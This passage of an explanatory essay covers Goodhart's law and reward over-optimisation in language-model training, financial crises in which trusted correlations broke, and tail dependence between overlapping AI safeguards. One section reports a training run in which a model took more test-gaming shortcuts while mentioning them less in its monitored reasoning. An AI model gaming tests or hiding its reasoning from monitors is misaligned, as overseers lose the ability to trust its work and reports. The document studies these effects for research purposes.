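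El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever it has shown them. The measure used to choose the algorithm's settings underestimated this attachment, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Of 100,000 settings, the one with the best measured score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates why independence is a doubtful assumption. The algorithm's own recommendations changed its users, which helped create the discrepancy.

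### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies outcomes by what happens to the goal as well as to the correlation. Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation fades to zero but the goal still reaches its maximum. It is weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. This definition of "strong" is stricter than the one in the earlier work, which required only a negative correlation among the top candidates.

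| Goal's tail | Discrepancy's tail | If independent | If dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | Benign | Benign when jointly normal |
| Light | Heavy | Weak | Strong in one example |
| Heavy | Light | No Goodhart effect | Not analysed |
| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which tail is heavier | Not analysed |

In the normal case, dependence changes only how much the goal gains. If a is the variance of the goal, v the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance, then for a high cut-off m the average goal score of the selected candidates is about

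m (a + c) / (a + v + 2c)

With a = 1 and v = 0.25, each extra point on the measure brings 0.8 points of the goal if the goal and the discrepancy are independent. A covariance of 0.25 lowers this to 0.71, because error makes up more of each high score, and a covariance of −0.25 raises it to 1. The result requires the goal to vary more than the discrepancy. Otherwise a + c could be negative, in which case higher scores on the measure would go with lower values of the goal.

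The conclusion changes more when the goal is light-tailed and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. If the two are independent, extreme selection returns the average goal score of the selected candidates to the overall average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where large discrepancies occur mostly when the goal score is low, and extreme selection drives that average to zero. It falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. With a minimum discrepancy of 1, an overall average goal score of 1 and a cut-off of 10, the selected candidates' average goal score is about 1/100 for b = 3 and about 1/10,000 for the lighter tail of b = 5.

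That reversal comes from how they built the example, so it doesn't mean that lighter tails are generally more dangerous. When large errors are rarer, an error of a given size requires a lower goal score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which errors have heavier tails at lower goal scores and there is no limit to how bad the selected candidates can be.

### A penalty for moving away from the original model

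Heavy tails also matter for how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Further training then adjusts the language model to earn a higher predicted score. The reward model always has some error, and developers know that its judgement is less reliable on answers unlike the ones it was trained on. So they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model and maximise

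E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where U is the reward model's score, π is the new policy, π₀ is the original one and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the score U into true usefulness V and an error X, and proves that penalising divergence from the original model can fail if the error is heavy-tailed. For any target score, there is a policy with a higher average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. If usefulness is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the original.

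The proof uses a policy that gives extreme answers more often than the original model does, though still rarely. Suppose the chance that the original model produces an answer scoring above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15, at a divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average rises by the same amount but the divergence falls to 0.0003.

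KL divergence weights each kind of answer by how often the new policy gives it, and counts the increase in its probability only logarithmically. An answer given once in 100,000 times therefore adds very little to the penalty, even though its score can dominate the average.

This method doesn't work when the scores have a light tail. If the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 10 in the same way would require a divergence of about 10, however extreme the chosen answers. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when usefulness and error are both light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the policy arbitrarily useful.

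These theorems show that bad policies exist but leave open whether training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which could still produce a useful model.

A bounded or light-tailed reward would rule out the catastrophic case, but it can create a problem when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading program is meant to make a profit, and financial returns have heavy tails. If its designers cap the reward, the reward doesn't train the program to account for huge gains or losses, which matter most in a crash.

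### Light-tailed reward models

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random text fragments, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, but its scores on Llama's output are more relevant because a chatbot starts from sensible text.

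Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, the researchers also searched directly for text with a high score. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the original model. Using it in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. This result makes a heavy tail less likely but doesn't rule it out, because they couldn't search every possible text.

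But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that when they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the language model's quality by a more trusted standard rose and then fell. If the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of usefulness, quality should have kept rising.

Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors aren't independent. An answer may get an inflated score because of features that people dislike, so raising the score makes the answer worse. They also consider that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavier tails than the open ones. They had no experiment that could decide between these explanations.

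They give an example of how little the error has to depend on usefulness for this to happen. Usefulness is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is usefulness plus an error. When usefulness is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise it is zero. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of usefulness, so the score looks unbiased. But very high scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, because errors that large are more common than answers that useful. As selection becomes more extreme, average usefulness returns to zero, its average before any selection.

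This example also limits what we can conclude from the benign case above. Majka and El-Mhamdi state in their summary that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when both tails are light, but they prove this only for jointly normal variables. In this example, both tails are light and the goal still gains nothing. Checking the tail of a reward model is therefore useful, but it is also necessary to check where the model's errors fall.

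### A geometric explanation

Karwowski and colleagues give an account of over-optimisation that does not require heavy tails. They consider environments with a finite number of states and actions, so rewards have an upper limit. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting less. A policy's total reward is then the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

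Because the sum is linear, each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If the directions of the proxy and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, training that starts inside the solid at first raises both. But when training reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

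A walker in a fenced field has the same problem if they want to get as far as possible in the direction 60 degrees clockwise from north, but have been told only to go north. The first kilometre north takes the walker half a kilometre towards the true goal. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs from south-east to north-west, and can only get further north by following it north-west. Each kilometre along the fence takes the walker 0.71 kilometres further north but 0.26 kilometres away from the true goal. Following the fence south-east would bring the walker closer to the true goal, but a walker told only to go north would reject that route because it leads south.

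Each new stretch of the path gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before, so the path turns further from the direction in which proxy reward rises fastest. More optimisation therefore makes the path more likely to turn against the true goal.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew true rewards at random and mixed in other random rewards to make proxies of varying quality. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Real designers don't pick rewards at random, so that figure is not an estimate of how often over-optimisation happens in practice. But the experiments show that the effect can occur without unusual errors or people gaming a target.

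The proposed remedy is to stop training early. A designer first estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the rate along a path that heads straight in the proxy's direction. For the walker, θ is 60°, which gives a threshold of 0.87. The rate along the fence is only 0.71, so the walker stops there. If the true goal were known to lie within 40° of north, the threshold would be 0.64 and the walker could safely continue, because even in the worst case the fence would still lead slightly towards the goal.

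The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as going further would make the policy worse at one plausible goal, even if it would make the policy better at most of the others. If the real angle is larger than the estimate of θ, the policy may do as badly as one trained with no safeguard.

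### Correlation under a reference policy

An optimised policy that exploits the gap between proxy and goal is an example of reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the model before optimisation or a human's current practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states the reference policy visits and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy then produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

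This definition excludes proxies that were never any good, and it ties the correlation to a particular reference policy, since a proxy can be good for one policy and poor for another. It also requires more than a fall from the peak. A policy that improves greatly and then loses half of its gain has over-optimised, but it hasn't hacked its reward in this sense.

The remedy in *Correlated Proxies* is again a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but with two changes. It compares occupancy measures, so it covers the situations a policy gets into as well as the actions it chooses there. It also replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence,

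χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

which rises much faster when a policy does something that used to be very rare.

A short calculation shows why this helps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, and the remainder can fall by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). So

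gain in true reward ≥ r × (gain in proxy reward) − √((1 − r²) χ²)

With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.93. If χ² were 100 instead, the true reward could fall by as much as 2.56. The penalty favours the first kind of policy.

A chi-squared penalty would also have stopped the trick with rare, extreme answers. When the new policy gave one-in-a-billion answers 1% of the time, the KL divergence was 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000. Aiming for scores above a million lowers the KL divergence to 0.0003 and raises the chi-squared divergence to about 100 million. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness even when it compares occupancy measures, so switching to chi-squared matters as well. But if the rewards have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite, a similar trick can beat the chi-squared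 penalty too.

The calculation also holds the environment fixed. It bounds the damage from changes in the policy's own behaviour, but a new regime could change r itself, even if the policy stayed close to the reference policy.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In a training run at Google, a measure and its goal moved in opposite directions. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If a model plans to pass a programming test by special-casing the expected answers, for instance, it often writes this down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

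Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were about 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

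The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and writing less let it keep any reward the shortcuts earned. In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less. But it was one small run with a model that was not part of any product, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

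## What happened in finance when correlations were trusted in a crisis?

In each experiment so far, a single system relied on a correlation that broke. In financial markets, many investors often rely on the same correlation, usually with borrowed money, and their own trades can help break it.

Investors use correlations mainly to limit their losses. They spread money over assets that seldom fall together, or they hedge by holding one asset because it tends to rise when another falls. Suppose an investor splits money equally between 100 equally risky bets. If the bets are independent, the typical swing in the total is a tenth of what it would be with everything on one bet. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the swing is more than half of what it would be with one bet. An investor who assumes the bets are independent will borrow far more than one who assumes a correlation of 0.3.

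A correlation can change in a crisis because a common shock hits many assets at once, or because investors who hold the same assets all have to sell at the same time. It can also change because economic conditions shift, so that two assets that used to move in opposite directions start to move together. Forced selling can be over within days, while a shift in economic conditions can last for years.

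### Portfolio insurance, 1987

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule for large investors such as pension funds. As Carlson explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007), a computer model calculated how to split a fund between shares and cash at each level of the market. When prices fell, the rule was to sell. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were cheaper to trade than the shares.

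A fund using the rule had to find buyers close to the last price, and a single fund usually could. But by October 1987, portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion, more than four times the amount at the start of the year, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). A typical model required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. Some pension funds had bought extra shares because they expected the insurance to get them out in time. A week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported critics' fears that the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

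On 14 October the US government announced a larger trade deficit than investors had expected, and news broke of a bill to end a tax break for company takeovers. Share prices fell by about 10% in three days. According to their models, the insurers should then have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, so some sold first.

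On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures worth $4 billion that day, about 40% of all futures sales by anyone other than market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell). Between 13 and 19 October, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3% of them changed hands. The Task Force blamed an "illusion of liquidity", meaning that the market could absorb one investor's sales but not everyone's at once.

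The usual link between futures and share prices also failed. The two normally stay in line because traders called arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. On Monday afternoon, delays in the New York Stock Exchange's order system made this too risky for many of them. Around midday on Tuesday, the Dow stood just above 1,700, while the futures at their lowest implied a level of about 1,400.

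Investigators disagreed about how much the insurers contributed to the fall in prices. The Task Force gave them a prominent role, while the Chicago exchange where most of the futures traded called them only one of many sources of selling. The CFTC (1988), the US futures regulator, argued that any spiral between futures and shares was at most a brief technical result of the fall in prices, not a cause of it.

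A trading halt on the Tuesday suggests that the insurers' selling did push prices down. When the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15, most insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After the futures market reopened, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the halt also hid the alarming futures prices and took away a cheap alternative to buying shares, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the insurers. London's share index was already down 10% by midday on the Monday, before New York had opened, and that day's selling in Chicago can hardly explain that fall.

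### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for wealthy people and institutions, and its partners included leading finance theorists. Many of its trades were bets that unusual gaps between related prices would narrow. If a risky bond became unusually cheap compared with a safe one, for example, such a fund could buy the risky bond and short the safe one, meaning borrow and sell it, then buy it back later. Each trade earned little, so LTCM borrowed heavily. It spread its trades over many countries and markets and expected low correlations between the trades.

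Long-Term Capital Management earned about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996. By August 1998 it had more than $125 billion in assets, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999). That was about $26 for every $1 of the $4.8 billion in investors' capital it had at the start of the year. A 4% fall in the value of those assets, with no gain on the fund's short positions, would have wiped out that capital.

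On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones that were easy to trade, so the gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August, which left it with $2.3 billion. Its positions were too big to sell quickly without further losses, and its lenders wanted more collateral. On 23 September, fourteen financial firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund.

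The Working Group concluded that risk models estimated in calmer periods had understated both the size of possible losses and the chance that they would occur at the same time. LTCM had diversified across markets but not across strategies. In almost every market it was betting that gaps would narrow, so a general widening could cause losses across its trades at once.

The lenders made a similar mistake. Each watched only its own dealings with LTCM, and none effectively checked the fund as a whole. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a review by the US General Accounting Office, describes a similar failing among regulators, who had looked at individual firms and markets but not at the links between industries.

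The common shock came first here, and the pressure to sell followed. In 2007, forced selling seems to have started the losses.

### The quantitative funds, August 2007

On 7 and 8 August 2007, US share prices rose, but some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds had some of their worst days. They were quantitative equity funds, which use statistical models to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short. Many were "market-neutral", meaning they bought and shorted equal amounts so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

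The funds kept their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple published strategy as a stand-in. Each day it gives share i, out of N shares, the weight

w(i) = −(R(i) − R(m)) / N

where R(i) is the share's return the day before and R(m) is the average return of all the shares. The strategy buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners, and it makes money if they swap places. The weights always add up to zero.

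This regularity had been weakening for years. Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attributed much of the decline to competition, as more money went into such funds. To maintain their returns, managers had to borrow more. A fund that held positions worth twice its capital in 1998 would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital in 2007 to earn the same return.

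The simulation for the week of the losses, with and without positions worth eight times the fund's capital, gave these returns:

| Date (August 2007) | S&P 500 share index | Strategy without borrowing | Strategy with positions of eight times capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
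| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that kept all its positions lost 1.7% over the week (the sum of the last column), which is not unusual. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have missed half of Friday's recovery and lost about 14%. Real funds reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move would be practically impossible if returns followed a normal distribution, so flawed risk models are a better explanation than bad luck.

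Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund or trading desk closed its market-neutral portfolio in a hurry. It may have needed cash after losing money on mortgage investments, which are harder to sell than shares. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it owns, which pushes their prices down, and buying back the shares it has shorted, which pushes their prices up. Every fund with similar positions then loses on both.

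Suppose fund A owns shares in a bank and has shorted an airline. Fund B has the same two positions, each worth four times its capital, and also owns shares in a brewery. Fund C owns only brewery shares. When A closes its positions, the bank's shares fall by 1% and the airline's rise by 1%. B loses 8% of its capital, although the average of the two share prices has not moved. B's lender asks for more collateral, so B sells its brewery shares, which lowers their price, and C loses money too. A and C had no holdings in common, and nobody comparing their portfolios or past returns would have expected them to fall together.

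Many funds had good reasons to resemble B. Quantitative managers studied the same historical data, so they tended to find the same patterns, such as cheap shares often doing well. Many also used the same few commercial risk models. Teams that had never spoken to each other could end up with much the same portfolio, and outsiders had little idea how crowded these trades had become.

Friday's recovery is the best evidence for this account. Price falls caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed in a day, whereas prices that fall only because somebody has to sell can recover once the selling stops. The losses were also worst among certain medium-sized companies, where such funds had most reason to trade, since the strategy earned little on the largest companies and the smallest were hard to trade in bulk. When Khandani and Lo ran the same strategy through August and September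 1998, LTCM's collapse had hardly any effect on it. By 2007, these strategies held more money and used more borrowing, and probably more firms held both credit investments and portfolios of this kind.

Khandani and Lo, in a follow-up also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, used records of individual trades to date the selling more closely. They found signs of steady selling in July and then two bursts, on the morning of 1 August and on 6 August, a little earlier than they had first thought. They also simulated a market maker's trades, which lost money in the week of the crisis but were profitable before and after it. This suggests that real market makers began pulling back on 8 August, when sellers needed them.

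All this evidence is indirect. No fund shared its records, and Khandani and Lo call their own hypotheses speculative. In their first paper they assumed that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but by the second they suspected that even those directly involved may not have fully understood it.

### Mortgage securities, 2007 and 2008

The mortgage losses that may have set off the August selling grew into a much larger crisis. Banks had pooled many home loans and sold claims on each pool in layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. The top layer's safety therefore depended on borrowers not defaulting together.

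A made-up pool of 100 loans shows how much correlation between defaults matters. Each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than 20 loans default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump. In a slump each loan has a 32% chance of default, and otherwise only 2%. The average is still 5%, so checking loans one by one would not reveal a difference, but the top layer now loses money about one time in ten.

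Many banks estimated the chance of joint defaults with the Gaussian copula, a formula that links the separate default risks of many loans or bonds. The actuary David Li proposed this use in 2000. Simple versions used a single correlation to describe how all the defaults were related. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in different places defaulted together.

Yet the mortgage losses may not have been very large. The economist Markus Brunnermeier, whose work Khandani and Lo summarise, likened the total expected losses to what investors lose when the US stock market drops by 2% or 3%, which is not rare. He attributes the severity of the crisis to forced selling. As prices fell, borrowers' finances got worse and lenders asked for more collateral, so borrowers had to sell assets, which pushed prices down further. Another economist, Gary Gorton, puts more weight on the long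 chain of securities built on other securities, which made it hard to see who would bear the losses.

Critics have called the formula a cause of the crisis, while its defenders say bankers misused it. Li had said in 2005 that very few people understood the essence of the model. A wrong correlation can explain why investors paid too much for top layers that were much riskier than they looked, but not why a fairly modest loss did so much damage, which Brunnermeier's spiral explains better.

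### Bonds as a hedge for shares since 2020

For most of this century, government bonds were the standard protection against a fall in shares, as in the classic portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs* (Adrian, Kramer and Malik, February 2026), an analysis for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), finds that the expected returns on shares and bonds tended to move in opposite directions between 2000 and 2019. Since around the end of 2019, both have tended to fall together when markets come under stress, most clearly in the United States and to varying degrees in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

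If shares fall by 20% and bonds rise by 5%, the classic portfolio loses 10%. If bonds fall by 10% instead, it loses 16%.

This looks more like a change in economic conditions than a passing panic. When investors fear a recession, they expect lower interest rates, which raise the value of existing bonds while shares fall. When they fear inflation, they expect higher interest rates, which lower the value of existing bonds and usually of shares too. So the correlation between shares and bonds depends on which fear dominates, and inflation has been the bigger worry since the pandemic. The old correlation was real, like Steele's link between wedding rings and births, but it depended on the conditions of its time.

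Adrian and colleagues also blame government borrowing. Governments have sold more bonds to fund their deficits while central banks have reduced their holdings, so private investors have had to absorb far more bonds and want higher returns in exchange. Meanwhile, investors have looked for safety elsewhere, and the price of gold more than doubled between the start of 2024 and early 2026. Adrian and colleagues don't establish how much of the change comes from inflation and how much from borrowing. If inflation is the main cause, bonds might recover their old role fairly soon, but large deficits could last much longer.

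The change could also lead to forced selling. Some hedge funds, and "risk parity" funds that try to balance the risk of different assets, use the past movements of shares and bonds to decide how much to borrow. If shares and bonds fall together, these funds lose money on both and may have to sell.

In *Rising Stock-Bond Volatility Correlation Is Undermining Global Risk Models*, Steil dates the change earlier, to about 2013. He compares two indexes of how much investors expect prices to swing, one for shares and one for US government bonds. Their correlation reached about 0.4 in the crises of the early 2000s and 2008 and then fell back towards zero, but it is now above 0.5 with no acute crisis. This is weaker evidence about hedging than it looks, because the indexes measure the size of expected swings and not their direction. Both would also jump if shares crashed and bonds soared, even though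 the bonds would then be working as a hedge. Steil also points out that share and bond prices have fallen together unusually often since the pandemic, which is more direct evidence about hedging.

### The technology sell-off of autumn 2026

When US shares fell in October and November 2026, investors had a new reason to ask whether bonds still protect them. Brady (2026) reported in *The stock market faces a worrying scenario* for Fortune that by 23 November the S&P 500 had fallen more than 11% from its October high and the Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, about 18%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was still close to 5%. "There should be a flight to safety and I don't see it," the wealth manager Bruce K. Lee told Brady.

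But the yield had eased. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so bonds seem to have gained a little while shares fell. That gain would have offset some of an investor's losses, whatever the level of the yield. This is a weaker hedge than many investors had hoped for, but it isn't the joint fall that Adrian and colleagues describe.

The cause of the sell-off is disputed. Brady lists heavy spending on AI, trouble at the chipmaker Nvidia, trade tensions, the results of the midterm elections and persistent inflation. The first two would be shocks to one industry and the companies that depend on it, while persistent inflation could hurt both shares and bonds. Lee suspects the trade war has put foreign governments and investors off US bonds. Purchases by America's trading partners were 60% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. That drop came before the sell-off, so at most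 it helps explain why bonds had little room to rise.

Some correlations did appear where investors might not have expected them. Shares in Caterpillar, known for its construction machinery, fell by about 28% in a month. They now trade like an AI supplier's because so much of the company's growth comes from data centres, so they gave little protection to anyone who had bought them to diversify away from technology.

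However, shares did not all move together. Traders can use "dispersion trades" to bet that individual shares will swing more than the index, which happens when the shares' movements partly cancel out. These trades lose money if all the shares fall together. Bartholomew (2026), in *Dispersion trades weather AI selloff, for now*, reported on 6 November that some versions had gained almost 7%. That was early in the sell-off, but it is a counterexample to the common saying that all correlations go to one in a crisis.

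### Fitted models and human decisions

In each of the crises from 1987 to 2008, a model estimated something or recommended a trade and people decided how much to rely on it, so none of them involved a learned policy that traded entirely by itself.

The portfolio insurance models of 1987 came from options theory and were not trained on data in the modern sense. People carried out the trades and lagged well behind the formulas. Over the weekend, one adviser told its client to sell 70% of the client's remaining shares on the Monday. The insurers' sales that Monday were huge but only a small fraction of what their models called for, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms. A fully automatic system could therefore well have done more damage. But traders using their own judgement also made the fall worse by selling ahead of the insurers.

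LTCM measured its risk with models fitted to past prices. Its managers decided how much to borrow for a given amount of measured risk, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets could not establish how large a margin of error they had left. The lenders also relied on judgement, accepting very little information from the fund because its partners were famous and its results excellent. People likewise chose to trust a number from a fitted model when they dealt with mortgage securities.

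The loss of bonds as a hedge affects both the 60/40 portfolio, which is a human rule of thumb, and risk parity funds, which calculate their positions from past data. Both depended on the same twenty years of experience.

The quantitative funds of 2007 came closest to a learned policy, because they picked shares using models fitted to past returns. People still decided to cut positions, sometimes because a lender's limit forced them to. Khandani and Lo call those cuts prudent for each fund but disastrous for the group, and they doubt that any particular algorithm had broken down. The analyst Matthew Rothman, who wrote about the losses as they happened, later said that the risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion". A model could correctly describe how a fund's holdings had behaved for ten years without accounting for how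 many other funds now owned the same shares.

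## How is dependence in extremes measured, and when is a breakdown only apparent?

Many of the investors in these crises had measured the link between two assets by their correlation over all the days in the data. Ordinary days dominate that number, just as calm cases dominate a policy's training, so it reveals little about the worst days. Statisticians have better tools for measuring dependence in extremes. They have also shown that a correlation can seem to jump in a crisis when the underlying relation hasn't changed, only because of which days someone chose to compare.

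### Copulas

Suppose two safeguards screen the same dangerous requests to an AI system. Each gives every request a danger score and misses the 1% it scores lowest. Knowing only these miss rates, we can't tell how many requests both will miss. It could be anywhere from none, if their blind spots don't overlap, to 1 in 100, if their blind spots are the same.

The missing information is in the copula, a function that describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed. To construct it, we replace each score with its rank, the fraction of requests that score no higher. Each safeguard's ranks are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, whatever scale its scores used. The copula C(u, v) is the probability that a request's first rank is at most u and its second rank is at most v.

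Müller (2026), in *An Introduction to Copulas*, gives the central result, which Sklar proved in 1959. Any joint distribution F of two variables can be written as

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

where F₁ and F₂ are the distributions of each variable alone. Conversely, any copula can go with any F₁ and F₂. An engineer could therefore test each safeguard separately until F₁ and F₂ were known perfectly and still know nothing about C, which is the trouble with testing the two alarm clocks one at a time.

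If the safeguards are independent, C(u, v) = uv, and 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. Every copula lies between max(u + v − 1, 0) and min(u, v), so the share of requests that gets past both safeguards is between 0 and 1 in 100.

The Gaussian copula, which banks used for pools of mortgages, converts each rank into the matching value of a normal distribution and assumes that the two values are jointly normal with correlation ρ. With ρ = 0.5, both safeguards miss about 13 requests in 10,000, which is 13 times as many as if they were independent. For the same pair of safeguards, an engineer who recorded only whether each one missed, and not its scores, would find a correlation of just 0.12 between the misses, which looks reassuringly small.

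### Tail dependence

The lower tail-dependence coefficient describes what happens to joint misses as misses become rarer. It is

λ = lim C(u, u) / u, as u approaches 0

If two safeguards each miss a share u of requests, C(u, u)/u is the probability that the second misses a request that the first has missed. The lower tail dependence coefficient is the value this probability approaches as u approaches zero. The upper coefficient is the equivalent for very high values.

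For a Gaussian copula, λ is zero for any correlation below 1. To see why, let X and Y be the two normal values, and let a miss be a value below −h. If both values are below −h, their sum is below −2h. The sum is normal with variance 2(1 + ρ), so

P(both miss) ≤ Φ(−kh), where k = √(2 / (1 + ρ))

and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value is below z. The chance that one safeguard misses is Φ(−h). Whenever ρ is below 1, k is above 1. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks so fast, roughly as e to the power −h²/2, that Φ(−kh) becomes a vanishing fraction of Φ(−h) as h grows.

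The Student t copula has the same correlation parameter and a second one, the degrees of freedom ν. Low values of ν mean heavy tails, and very high values bring it close to the Gaussian copula. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, give its coefficient as

λ = 2 P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)))

where T follows a Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 1.29. T exceeds that about 12.7% of the time, so λ is about 0.25.

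The difference comes from a shared shock. A t-distributed pair is a normal pair in which both values have been divided by the same random number. When that number is close to zero, both values become extreme at once, even if their correlation is zero. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0, λ is still about 0.08, so two safeguards can be uncorrelated and still miss some of the same requests, however rare their misses become. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) starts from this description and builds variants that allow different groups of variables to have different shocks.

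Here is how often both safeguards miss under each assumption, with a correlation of 0.5 for both copulas and 4 degrees of freedom for the t copula:

| Each safeguard misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, Gaussian copula | Both miss, t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 13 in 10,000 | 29 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 54 in a million | about 260 in a million |

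If the miss rate of each of two safeguards falls tenfold, joint misses become 100 times rarer when the safeguards are independent, about 24 times rarer under the Gaussian copula, and only about 11 times rarer under the t copula. With tail dependence, the second safeguard therefore cuts misses by roughly the same factor however reliable both become. Under the t copula, when each safeguard has a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the second still misses about 26% of what the first misses.

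Two safeguards can have a tail dependence coefficient of zero and still miss many of the same requests, because the coefficient describes the limit as misses become ever rarer, and real safeguards miss requests at a rate above zero. For example, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8 has a coefficient of zero, but if it describes two safeguards that each miss 1% of requests, each one still misses more than a third of the requests that the other misses.

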